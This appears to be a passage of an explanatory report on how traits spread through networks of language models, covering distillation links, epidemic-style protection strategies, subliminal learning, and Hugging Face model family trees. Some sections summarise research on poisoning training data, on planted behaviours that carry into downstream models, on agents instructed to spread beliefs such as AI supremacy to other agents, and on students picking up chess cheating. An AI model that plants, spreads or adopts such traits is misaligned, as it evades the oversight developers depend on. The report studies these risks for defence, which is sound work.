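The guarantee covers weighted and unweighted averages, but a developer may care more about how many models pass a safety standard. With a pass mark of 0.75 in the four-model network, only T passes if T is anchored, while both B and D pass if B is anchored. The best first choice therefore changes, and diminishing returns can disappear. For example, if a student takes 45% of its text from each of two teachers, anchoring one teacher brings the student to 0.45 and anchoring both brings it to 0.90. Only the second anchor then appears to help the student, because the first leaves it below the pass mark.

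Hunter and Zaman can give no guarantee for the number of people above a threshold. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) proves a stronger negative result for the median opinion, which matters in elections because it shows where the majority lies. In their model, a campaigner makes k people keep to their own private opinions. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable median, and the same holds for any other quantile. Kempe and colleagues find a similar barrier in cascades when each node has a fixed threshold instead of a random one.

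These results concern worst-case networks. On real data, Ristache and colleagues' methods often found a small group that could shift the median considerably. They can also solve the problem exactly on directed trees, such as a family of models with one teacher each. When the goal is to raise the lowest score, greedy choice can fail in a very simple network. If two groups of models have no links between them, any first anchor leaves the lowest score at zero, so comparing first anchors doesn't help find the best pair.

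Reversed effects, where more of a trait in one model leads to less of it in another, are a more serious problem because they can undermine the guarantee even for the average. Suppose X and Y each respond to the other with a weight of −0.9, and ten students learn half from X and half from Y. Anchoring X alone pushes Y to −0.9, which leaves each student at 0.05 and the total at only 0.6. Anchoring Y alone does the same. Choosing two anchors greedily would select two isolated models, which add 1 each for a total of 2, whereas anchoring X and Y together would give 12.

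Small amounts of curation are easier to handle. *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs* (2024) considers networks with negative links and a campaigner who changes k people's internal opinions without fixing what they express. The overall opinion is a weighted sum of the internal ones, so the gains add up and the best k people are those with the largest gains. Likewise, sorting models by their small-share scores would still work if some links were negative and reversed the effect of curation, as long as the developer knew which ones.

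The proof also assumes that every anchored model reaches the same top value. Without that assumption, curating a good teacher's student badly can do more harm than leaving the student alone. For example, suppose T is anchored at 1 and A is at 0.60. If less careful curation then holds A at 0.5, B and D fall too, and the total drops by 0.15.

### Do networked language models average?

Researchers have begun to test averaging models on groups of language models that talk to one another. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. Each agent started with an assigned view on climate change, vaccines or gun control, read a sample of its neighbours' posts and wrote its own. A separate model scored the posts from −1 to 1. The researchers then compared how well eight equations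 predicted the opinions in new runs.

Plain averaging predicted opinions poorly. Adding a constant pull towards an opinion that depended on the model and the topic cut the error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88%. Accounting for attachment to the assigned starting view made almost no difference, and neither did giving more weight to neighbours with similar opinions. Equations that left out the neighbours were sometimes the most accurate.

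Probine and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In some, averaging models described small groups well, but Yazici and colleagues (2026) found that agents did not reach the consensus that plain averaging predicts.

The linear model already includes a constant pull towards human text, so the best-fitting equations have a similar form. Their fitted weights show how much influence neighbours have. An agent's attachment to its own current opinion affects only how quickly it settles, so the long-run weight on neighbours is their fitted weight divided by the sum of all weights except the one on the agent's own current opinion. Neighbours therefore account for 1% of the long-run outcome for Llama 3.1 on gun control and 49% for Gemma 3 on the same topic. A small lasting push on one agent would raise the network's total opinion by 1.01 times the push in the first case and 1.95 times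 in the second, averaged over which agent is pushed. The same average is 1.81 in the four-model example. Where agents barely respond to their neighbours, as with Llama 3.1 here, it hardly matters which one is influenced.

A result from Probine and colleagues supports using data shares as link weights. They compared weights based on how often one agent saw another's posts with weights fitted separately to every link. The fitted weights matched the training runs slightly better but improved predictions on new runs little or not at all.

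The experiments have clear limits. The prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned views, each test set had only eight starting configurations, and the pull may partly reflect how the researchers measured opinions. Most importantly, the agents' parameters never changed. Retraining on other models' outputs can alter a model's trained tendencies, so the pull that dominated these conversations could weaken over successive generations.

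## Choosing models to protect against a harmful trait

A developer may also want to use human judgments to keep a harmful trait in one model from reaching the others. With too few judgments to protect every model, the developer has to choose which ones to protect, as health authorities do when they have too little vaccine for everyone. Targeted immunization is the task of choosing a fixed number of nodes to protect so that something harmful spreads as little as possible. Most of the theory comes from work on diseases and computer viruses.

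### Why random vaccination fails

*Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) studies a disease that nodes can catch again after they recover. An infected node passes it to each healthy neighbour at one rate and recovers at another. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with diseases that leave survivors immune, where every outbreak eventually ends. A harmful trait is more like the first kind of disease, since a retrained model can lose the trait and pick it up again.

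Let λ be the infection rate divided by the recovery rate, and let k be a node's number of links. The disease persists only if λ exceeds a threshold:

λ_c = (average of k) / (average of k²)

If every node has k links, the threshold is 1/k. Hubs lower the threshold because they raise the average squared number of links far more than the average number of links. A hub catches the disease more easily than other nodes and then passes it to more of them.

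Vaccinating a random fraction g of the nodes reduces the effective rate to λ(1 − g), so the disease dies out once g exceeds:

g_c = 1 − λ_c/λ

In a network of 100 people, suppose 90 have two links each and ten have 20. The average number of links is 3.8 and the average of the squared number of links is 43.6, which gives a threshold of about 0.087. If λ is 0.25, random vaccination has to cover 65% of the people to stop the disease. Vaccinating only the ten hubs is enough, because it raises the threshold for everyone else to about 0.68. If all 100 people had 3.8 links each, the threshold would be 0.26, and with the same λ the disease would die out without any vaccine.

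Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani mainly study scale-free networks, in which the number of nodes with k links falls off slowly, as a power of k. For the powers usual in real networks, the average of k² grows without limit as the network grows. The threshold therefore falls to zero, and random vaccination works only if it covers everyone. They simulated two networks with an average of six links per node and λ at 0.25. In the network without strong hubs, random vaccination stopped the disease at about 38% coverage, and choosing the best-connected nodes did no better. In the scale-free network, the disease persisted when half the nodes were vaccinated at random, but vaccinating the best-connected 16% stopped it. On a map of 6,313 Internet nodes, vaccinating a random quarter cut the infection level by less than half.

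The result is weaker for small networks. By their approximate formula for a finite scale-free network, random vaccination at the same λ has to cover about 81% of the nodes in a network of a million, but only about 32% in a network of 50. Someone overseeing a few dozen models therefore has less to gain from finding the hubs than these simulations suggest.

### Vaccinating without a map

Finding the hubs directly requires a map of the links, which often nobody has. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes a method that works without one. Health workers pick people at random, ask each to name a random acquaintance, and vaccinate the acquaintance. A person with 20 links is ten times as likely to be named as a person with two. In the 100-person example, a random person has a 10% chance of being a hub, while a random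 acquaintance has a 53% chance.

In scale-free networks, this lowers the fraction that needs vaccinating from nearly everyone to about 25%. Vaccinating only people whom at least two others have named lowers it further. Cohen and colleagues also expect people to cheat less when naming a contact than when reporting how many contacts they have. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) gives a similar figure of 20–25%. It notes that vaccinating the hubs directly is still more efficient, and proposes another local method that is nearly as efficient.

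A version for models would pick a model at random, ask its developer to name one of its teachers, and check that teacher. In the four-model network, T teaches A and B, A also teaches B, and B teaches D. If the chance of naming a teacher is proportional to the share of data it supplies, the developers would name T 43% of the time, B 38%, A 19% and D never. Ranking the models by how far anchoring each one spreads a wanted trait happens to give the same order. However, the method relies on honest answers, and a developer who distilled from a rival without permission has a reason to lie.

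### Breaking the network apart

The best-connected nodes are not always the best ones to protect. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, look for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into small, separate pieces. This task is called optimal percolation. They give each node a collective influence score:

CI(i) = (k_i − 1) × the sum of (k_j − 1) over all nodes j at distance ℓ from i

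Their method removes the node with the highest score, updates the link counts and repeats. A node with few links can score highly if it is near hubs. Suppose node W links to three hubs, and each hub links to nine other nodes that have no other links, making 31 nodes in total. With ℓ = 1, W scores 2 × (9 + 9 + 9) = 54. Each hub has ten links but scores only 9 × 2 = 18, because nine of its neighbours add nothing to its score. Removing W splits the network into three pieces of ten nodes each, while removing a hub leaves 21 nodes connected.

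Morone and Makse found many such weakly connected nodes in real data. On a network of Twitter users, four common rankings, including number of links, needed about 50% more removals than their method to break the network apart. One reason is that the hubs mostly linked to each other, so removing another achieved little. Their method also needed the fewest vaccinations on a contact network built from the phone calls of 14 million people in Mexico. The theory is exact only for random networks with few short loops, and groups of models that train on one another have many short loops.

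Morone and Makse present the same set as the best one for spreading information. According to *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2017), this is exactly true only if a node becomes active once all but one of its neighbours are active. Radicchi and Castellano tested the idea on 51 real networks, using the independent cascade model, in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks* (2016). The best nodes for blocking were poor starting points for spreading, often worse than the same number of nodes chosen at random.

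They also found that the best spreaders change with the probability of transmission. The same is true in the 31-node network. If each link transmits 10% of the time, a cascade from a hub reaches 2.04 nodes on average, and one from W reaches 1.57. W becomes the better starting point only when links transmit more than 39% of the time.

### Does a trait spread like an infection?

A model with many teachers divides a single training set among them, whereas in an epidemic every additional infected neighbour adds to a node's risk. In the linear model, let x now measure a harmful trait, with 0 for human text and 1 for a model that always has the trait. If every model takes at least a share h of its data from people, the highest x in the network falls by at least that share each round, unless something keeps a model at 1. With 20% human data, the highest x is at most a third of its starting value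 after five rounds.

So there is no outbreak threshold for hubs to lower. A teacher with a thousand students passes its trait to more models than a teacher with two, but the students don't make the teacher worse unless it trains on their output. Hubs affect how many models one bad teacher reaches, but not whether the trait sustains itself.

An outbreak can happen only if the links amplify the trait, passing on more of it than they receive. If every model has at least 20% human data, each link has to multiply the trait by more than 1.25 before it can grow from a small start. The four-model network is much safer because its only loop runs between T and A, with shares of 10% and 60%, so each link would have to multiply the trait by about 4.1. If two models each took 90% of their data from the other, a factor of only 1.11 would be enough.

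Selection can provide this amplification. Suppose that in the two-answer example of a single model, the answer that curators pick 75% of the time is a flattering one. While flattery is rare, each round of picking multiplies its share by 1.5. If the human text contains no flattery, mixing in a share h of it then multiplies flattery's share by 1 − h. Flattery grows if 1.5 × (1 − h) is above 1, which requires h to be below one third, and dies out if h is above one third. It settles at half of all outputs with 20% human data and at 78% with 10%.

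This is an epidemic threshold of the same form as the one for random vaccination, with human data in place of vaccine. The curators cause the harmful trait to spread, so spending more of the budget on judges with the same preferences would keep it spreading.

### Traits that filtering doesn't remove

A curator can at least see flattery. Subliminal learning, such as the owl preference that Cloud and colleagues (2025) passed on through filtered number sequences, is harder to deal with because no reader would notice the trait in the data. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, a follow-up by a team that includes some of the original researchers, tested more complex traits. The comparison column gives the untrained model's rate for counting and chess, and the rate on prompts without a female name for the French test:

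| Trait | Data the student trained on | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Number sequences | 0.0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheating in a chess game | Number sequences | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The students acquired between a quarter and just over half of the difference between the comparison rate and the teacher's rate, so the trait weakened at each of these links. If each later generation passed on the same fraction, only 1.5–15% of the original difference would remain after three generations. However, each experiment covers a single link, and a later student might respond differently.

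The French and chess students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than its finished text. When Dubiński and colleagues used only finished text for the French test, they needed 50 times as much data, and the rate peaked at 17.0%.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The rank sets the number of added weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect rose and then fell with rank, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the rise and fall to using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank,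 models trained at the lowest ranks picked up the trait most strongly.

After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly, so LoRA isn't necessary for the effect. Feng and colleagues also found that penalties meant to keep a student close to its original state made the effect stronger. The same dataset can therefore be nearly harmless to one student and greatly change another, and a link weight based only on data shares doesn't capture this difference.

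Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's outputs shifts the student's in a similar direction. They could use these shifts to partly predict which preferences students would learn. For four of the 16 animals they tested in one model, adding the corresponding shift to the model's activations didn't change its stated preference, and students didn't learn those preferences either. Dubiński and colleagues find that a single shift of this kind reproduces only a narrower version of the counting skill, so the explanation may not cover complex traits.

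### Shared ancestry

In Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting test, as in the original owl study, no trait passed between different base models. A Nemotron student of a Qwen teacher scored 9.5% and a control scored 9.3%, although training Nemotron directly on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

A shared base model makes transfer much stronger, but it isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small Pythia models on number sequences and counted the students that showed the teacher's preference more strongly than every control:

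| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The pattern changes in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built from a different base model passed on the preference more strongly than a teacher built from the student's own. Traits can also cross families through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues review experiments where this happened despite careful filtering, though later readers could often find faint traces of the preference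 in the text. Ancestry is therefore a useful guide to hidden traits when a student trains on number sequences or similar outputs, but much less useful for other kinds of distillation.

Models also differ in how well they pass on a trait and how readily they pick one up. Tang and colleagues compared versions of the same model saved at different stages of its original training, and some were good teachers but poor students. Multiplying a teacher score by a student score, with a correction for how close together the two stages were, explained about 95–98% of the variation in how much of the trait was passed on. If this held between separate models, mapping 50 of them could take 100 estimated scores instead of tests of 2,450 teacher–student pairs. The scores can depend on the trait, though, so one set might not be enough.

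### Poisoned data and contact between agents

Someone may also plant a harmful trait deliberately. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined models whose training data had been poisoned with examples meant to cause bad behaviour. The models misbehaved on the relevant prompts, but under 0.1% of the synthetic data they produced contained the planted content. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts developers use to generate synthetic data. In four tests covering 4.3 million prompts, no more than 0.24% touched on the poisoned topics.

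The data share can therefore greatly overstate the danger of a narrow behaviour. D takes 80% of its text from B, yet it might barely pick up a fault that B shows only on one rare topic. But this protection is accidental. Liang and colleagues also built poisoning designed to appear in answers to unrelated prompts, and it affected the downstream models about as much as the original model.

Language models can also influence each other without training. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one of six agents on a shared coding project an unusual belief and an instruction to spread it. Benign beliefs, such as a deep concern for whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs spread much less when the first agent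 could contact only one other, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost completely.

Epidemic theory probably fits agents passing ideas to each other better than it fits distillation. An agent that adopts an idea can send it to every contact at full strength, whereas each source of a training set supplies only a share of the data.

The effect of contact also varies a lot between models. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had language models play games that reward betrayal and gave them personality questionnaires before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.3's agreeableness score fell by 0.17 when all three players had neutral instructions and by 0.32 when one of the other players had malicious instructions. The score of gpt-oss-120b didn't change in either case.

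Contact between agents doesn't change a model's parameters, so its effects disappear when an agent starts afresh, unless the agent has saved notes that bring them back. A sentence in the instructions can often prevent these effects, while curating training data is slow and expensive. If a developer later trains a model on the agents' conversations, the effects can enter that model's parameters, so the conversations need the same checks as any other synthetic data.

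### Which models to protect

The four-model network shows how protecting against a trait differs from spreading one. In the table, the model at the top of a column always has the harmful trait, and people hold the model in the row at 0. Each entry is the total of the trait across all four models. The last column is the average if each model is equally likely to be the source.

| Protected model | T is the source | A is the source | B is the source | D is the source | Average |
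|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.46 | 1.69 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| T | **0** | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| A | 1.54 | **0** | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| B | 1.60 | 1.10 | **0** | 1.00 | **0.93** |
| D | 2.08 | 1.43 | 1.00 | **0** | 1.13 |

B is the best model to protect when nobody knows where a harmful trait will start. It receives traits from both T and A and passes them on to D. T is the best model for spreading a wanted trait, but it learns almost entirely from people, so protecting it does little unless the harmful trait starts there.

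If T is known to be the source but belongs to another company that won't fix it, A is the best model to protect. Protecting A removes 0.92 of the trait, and protecting B removes 0.86. The order was reversed for spreading a wanted trait from an anchored T. This is because protecting a model helps in proportion to x, the amount it would otherwise pick up, while anchoring it helps in proportion to 1 − x, the amount it still lacks. Each amount is multiplied by the model's effect on itself and everything downstream. Models close to a source are therefore better candidates for protection than for spreading.

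For a hidden trait, the choice of which model to protect can change again depending on which models share a base model. Suppose T, B and D share one, A has a different one, and the trait passes only between models with the same base. If the trait starts in T, A never picks it up, so protecting A achieves nothing, while protecting B removes all 0.54 of the trait outside T. A developer may therefore need two maps, one of every training link for visible traits and one of only the links between models with the same base for hidden traits.

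### Checking the teacher

Curation works only if the curators can recognise the trait in the outputs they compare. A person choosing between two lists of numbers, for example, cannot tell which one came from a teacher that loves owls. Protecting a student from such a trait may mean using the human judgments on its teacher instead, because the trait is usually stronger there and appears in ordinary answers.

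Suppose T shows a harmful trait in 1% of its answers. People have to read about 300 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which costs about $390 at $1.30 per judgment. In the linear model, D shows the trait 38% as often, so the same chance of seeing it there takes about 780 answers and $1,010. Both cost far less than the $65,000 estimated earlier for curating a twentieth of a million-example training set. Finding the trait doesn't remove it, but a developer who finds it before training on that teacher's data can discard the data.

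This calculation assumes that the trait appears at random. Dubiński and colleagues' French-speaking students never used French on prompts without a female name, so no number of such prompts would have exposed them. Context also mattered for Nief and colleagues' student, which named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but 13% of the time without one. The form of the question matters too. Feng and colleagues' students often named no animal when asked for their favourite, but mentioned the preferred one in everyday answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that distillation can also increase related traits, so checks should cover those as well.

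A teacher's behaviour also doesn't fully reveal what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that stated it. When the statements came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. They conclude that a check should cover the teacher's own training data as well as its answers.

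Some checks need few human judgments. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify hidden traits from how training changed a student's weights, without access to the training data. A developer with the weights of both the students and their base models could use such a method to scan many students and save human judgments for those that look suspicious.

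## The training links between today's models

Nobody has a full list of links and data shares for real models like the one given for the four-model network. The largest public record is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and downloadable models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on the site.

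### Family trees

Developers who build one model from another can name the parent in the new model's metadata. The new model may be a fine-tuned version, which is the parent trained further on new data, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights like those LoRA trains. It may also be a quantization, which stores the parent's weights at lower precision to save memory, or a merge, which combines the weights of several models.

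Following these records back gives a family tree with a base model at its root. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct children, five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantizations. Only two of them, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but the tree still spans five generations.

Most trees are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links from a parent model to a fine-tuned child. About 21% of those children have a grandparent, and 6% have a great-grandparent. There are about 120 million pairs of siblings in the same trees, so the average fine-tuned model shares its parent with roughly 1,250 others. A few parents with thousands of children each must account for most of those pairs.

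Laufer and colleagues also measured family resemblance by comparing the words in models' metadata. Members of one family were more alike than random pairs, and siblings were more alike than parent and child. If changes were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers tend to change the same things in the same direction.

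Suppose each child changes a trait with probability m, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m, and two siblings match with probability (1 − m)² + m². Siblings are therefore more likely to match each other than their parent only when m is above one half. If m is 0.7, for example, a child matches its parent 30% of the time and its sibling 58% of the time.

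Licences change in 15% of cases and the listed task in 23%, so these two traits probably don't explain the result. Automatically added text is a more likely cause. About 30% of derivatives have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", and siblings' metadata can include the same tag naming their shared parent. The finding is therefore about how developers describe their models, and it doesn't establish that siblings behave alike, which is what matters for oversight.

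### A few large roots

In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced 98,436 of 109,211 models (90%) back to 161 root models. The deepest chain starts from Cohere's Command R and runs to 40 generations, but most chains are no more than two generations deep.

This concentration could make oversight much cheaper. In some of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, human data became worthwhile once spending reached $13,000. At that amount per model, curating data for the 161 roots would cost $2.1 million, compared with about $1.3 billion for their 98,436 descendants.

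However, Ma and colleagues' sample favours large families. They began with 2,975 models that applications on Hugging Face use, then added every ancestor and descendant they could find. A large family is more likely to enter the sample than a model without relatives, because any member used in an application brings in all the others. The figure for all of Hugging Face is probably lower.

*HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) mapped 334,020 models and 68,634 datasets in June 2025. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest family, with 7,544 descendants, nearly half of them quantizations. The ten largest families together contained at most 16% of all derived models. Overseeing only a handful of root models would therefore cover only a small part of the network.

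Alibaba's Qwen models now have the most derivatives. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report counted 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to an excerpt published by Constellation Research. In August, Alibaba's own count was over 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). The newest figure is more than 170,000, from Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 30 November, as reported in a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

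The two August figures differ by a factor of two, probably because they count different things as derivatives. Qwen is a family of more than 460 models, so curating "Qwen" would mean choosing among many roots. In Rahman and colleagues' map, Qwen2.5-7B had 6,733 descendants and Qwen2.5-32B had 3,909.

### Three kinds of link

The links in the four-model network show which models trained on another model's outputs, unlike a family tree, which shows which models copied another's weights. Models can also be connected through a shared dataset.

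| Kind of link | What the new model receives | Where a record may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights | Model metadata |
| Dataset | Text that other models may also train on | Model and dataset descriptions |
| Distillation | A teacher's answers or scores | Research papers, company statements and the teacher's usage logs |

Family trees have no loops, because a parent must exist before anyone can build a child from it. Rahman and colleagues found that only 5,047 of their 402,654 nodes were in loops of any kind, and the largest group was 478 datasets. The closed loops that can cause model collapse, or make curation backfire, would therefore mostly run through training data, where records are worst.

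Ma and colleagues found only 68 links among 2,474 datasets, and nearly half of the related datasets may belong to one collection, Tülu 3, which has 32 members. Rahman and colleagues rank datasets by how many models train on them, but many of the top entries have the names of models, such as Mistral-v0.1 and TinyLlama. Several counts are exactly 300, which suggests their software reached a limit. Their ranking is therefore a poor guide to which datasets are hubs.

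Records of what models were trained on are also getting worse. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face downloads, reports that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Even when a dataset is disclosed, a distillation link can be missing from the record if the dataset's description doesn't say which model wrote the text.

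A model that is a hub for one kind of link may not appear on a map of another. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so GPT-4 can't be the root of a public family tree, but researchers at Alibaba and elsewhere have used its answers to train other models. The model with the most children also isn't necessarily the most popular with users. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most children, but a detector of explicit images had the most downloads.

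Which hub matters more can depend on the trait. Suppose 100 models start from one root, and developers fine-tune 80 of them entirely on one closed teacher's answers and the other 20 on human text. For a trait that fine-tuning changes little, a child might keep 70% of the root's behaviour and take 30% from the new data. Anchoring the root would raise the children's total score by 70, and anchoring the teacher by 24. For a trait that fine-tuning almost replaces, with 10% from the root and 90% from the new data, anchoring the root would raise the total by 10, and anchoring the teacher by 72.

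### How long a curated root stays useful

A derivative normally copies its parent's weights once, so if people curate the parent later, existing derivatives don't change unless their developers start again from the new version. The linear model assumes that every model keeps retraining on its sources, so it overstates what late curation of a root can do.

Hugging Face reports that activity around an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If the rate of new derivatives falls exponentially with that average, the share still to come t weeks after release is e^(−t/6), which is 72% after two weeks, 37% after six and 14% after twelve. The small annotation contract that Lambert describes takes six weeks, so even if a developer signed it on release day, almost two thirds of the derivatives would already have been made when the judgments arrived.

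The largest families may allow more time, since Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Even so, a developer who wants derivatives to inherit a behaviour should add it before release.

Some old models also stay in use for years. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, none of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 came out that year, and 13 dated from 2022. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes many downloads of old models to automated software that loads them without meaningful use. Download counts are therefore not a reliable way to weight models by how much people use them, if the goal calls for that.

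The effect of curation can also fade when a new version replaces the root model. If the new version takes 30% of its data from the old version's outputs and the rest from ordinary human text, then under the linear model it retains 30% of the curated behaviour, and the version after that retains 9%. A developer could avoid most of this loss by saving the curated examples and training every version on them. But Lambert advises judging a model's own outputs, which suggests that old examples would gradually become less useful.

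How fine-tuners change the root's behaviour may matter more than how many fine-tuners there are. Their treatment of licences is a reason for concern. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses, including sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms. Yet when a derivative of a Gemma model has a different licence, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. If fine-tuners remove a curated behaviour as consistently as they drop these terms, curating the root would achieve little, however large its family.

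Measuring this would cost little compared with curation. At $1.30 per judgment, people could compare 300 answers from each of ten derivatives with the root's answers for $3,900. If most of the ten had lost the behaviour, the money would probably do more good if spent on the data or tools that fine-tuners share. Unsloth, a community account that prepares models for fine-tuning, is one such source. Constellation Research's excerpt lists it as the third-largest source of derivatives, and many of its models extend the Qwen family.

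The network changes quickly. Rahman and colleagues found that, over three weeks in mid-2025, developers added about 3,800 models a day to Hugging Face and deleted about 780. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the site's new model, dataset and application pages, according to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com).

### Distillation between rival developers

Developers have less reason to disclose a training link when the teacher model belongs to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to train competing systems, although distillation is generally legal.

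Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of training on outputs from its model Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the activity it describes concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. The post includes no replies from the companies.

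These counts don't give link weights. If MiniMax had trained on all 13 million exchanges, Claude's share would be 65% in a set of 20 million examples and 6.5% in a set of 200 million. Outsiders know neither the total nor how many of the exchanges the company kept.

The share of a student's training data that came from a teacher could also understate the teacher's influence. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. If DeepSeek used those grades as rewards, Claude's preferences could shape the student even if the student never trained on Claude's text.

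The links can also change within a day. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Human judgments about the older Claude would then have had much less influence on MiniMax's model, unless the new Claude had learned the same behaviour.

Anthropic argues that models trained in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though it gives no test results. The claim is plausible for a student that learns mainly from coding answers, since these rarely show how Claude responds to a dangerous request. The same link might then pass on a skill almost fully but a curated refusal hardly at all. Someone who gave the link the same weight for every trait would overestimate how far human oversight of Claude extends to the student.

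Research papers provide more direct evidence of some links. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. The university and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters's requests for comment.

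Reuters also reports that in September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. At an earlier meeting in July, according to a US official, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's position is closer to Washington's, but the company has a commercial interest in stopping the practice and uses the accusation to argue for controls on chip exports.

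None of this evidence separates the effect of distillation from the other causes. The number of examples doesn't show how large the effect is either, because 10,750 examples are a tiny part of a large model's training data but may be most of what it sees in its final stage of training. A developer could measure the effect by training the same student with and without the teacher's answers, but no accused company has an obvious reason to publish that comparison.

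Influence can also cross borders more than once. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or converted copies of Chinese models. An American company's curation could therefore reach another American model through a Chinese one, and a map of only American models would omit that link.

### Identifying a model's teacher

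Developers' descriptions are the easiest evidence to use but are often missing. Rahman and colleagues found that only 2.79% of 1.8 million models had a model tree, and about 550,000 had no metadata beyond a name. They filled some gaps by following links between web pages and by searching documentation for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2".

People can identify a model's parents more carefully. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used paid, trained annotators to record details of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, including their parents. An expert checked about a tenth of the labels and found every category at least 90% accurate. If each link in a family tree were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, a trace through three generations would be right 73% of the time. These figures apply only to what developers have written down.

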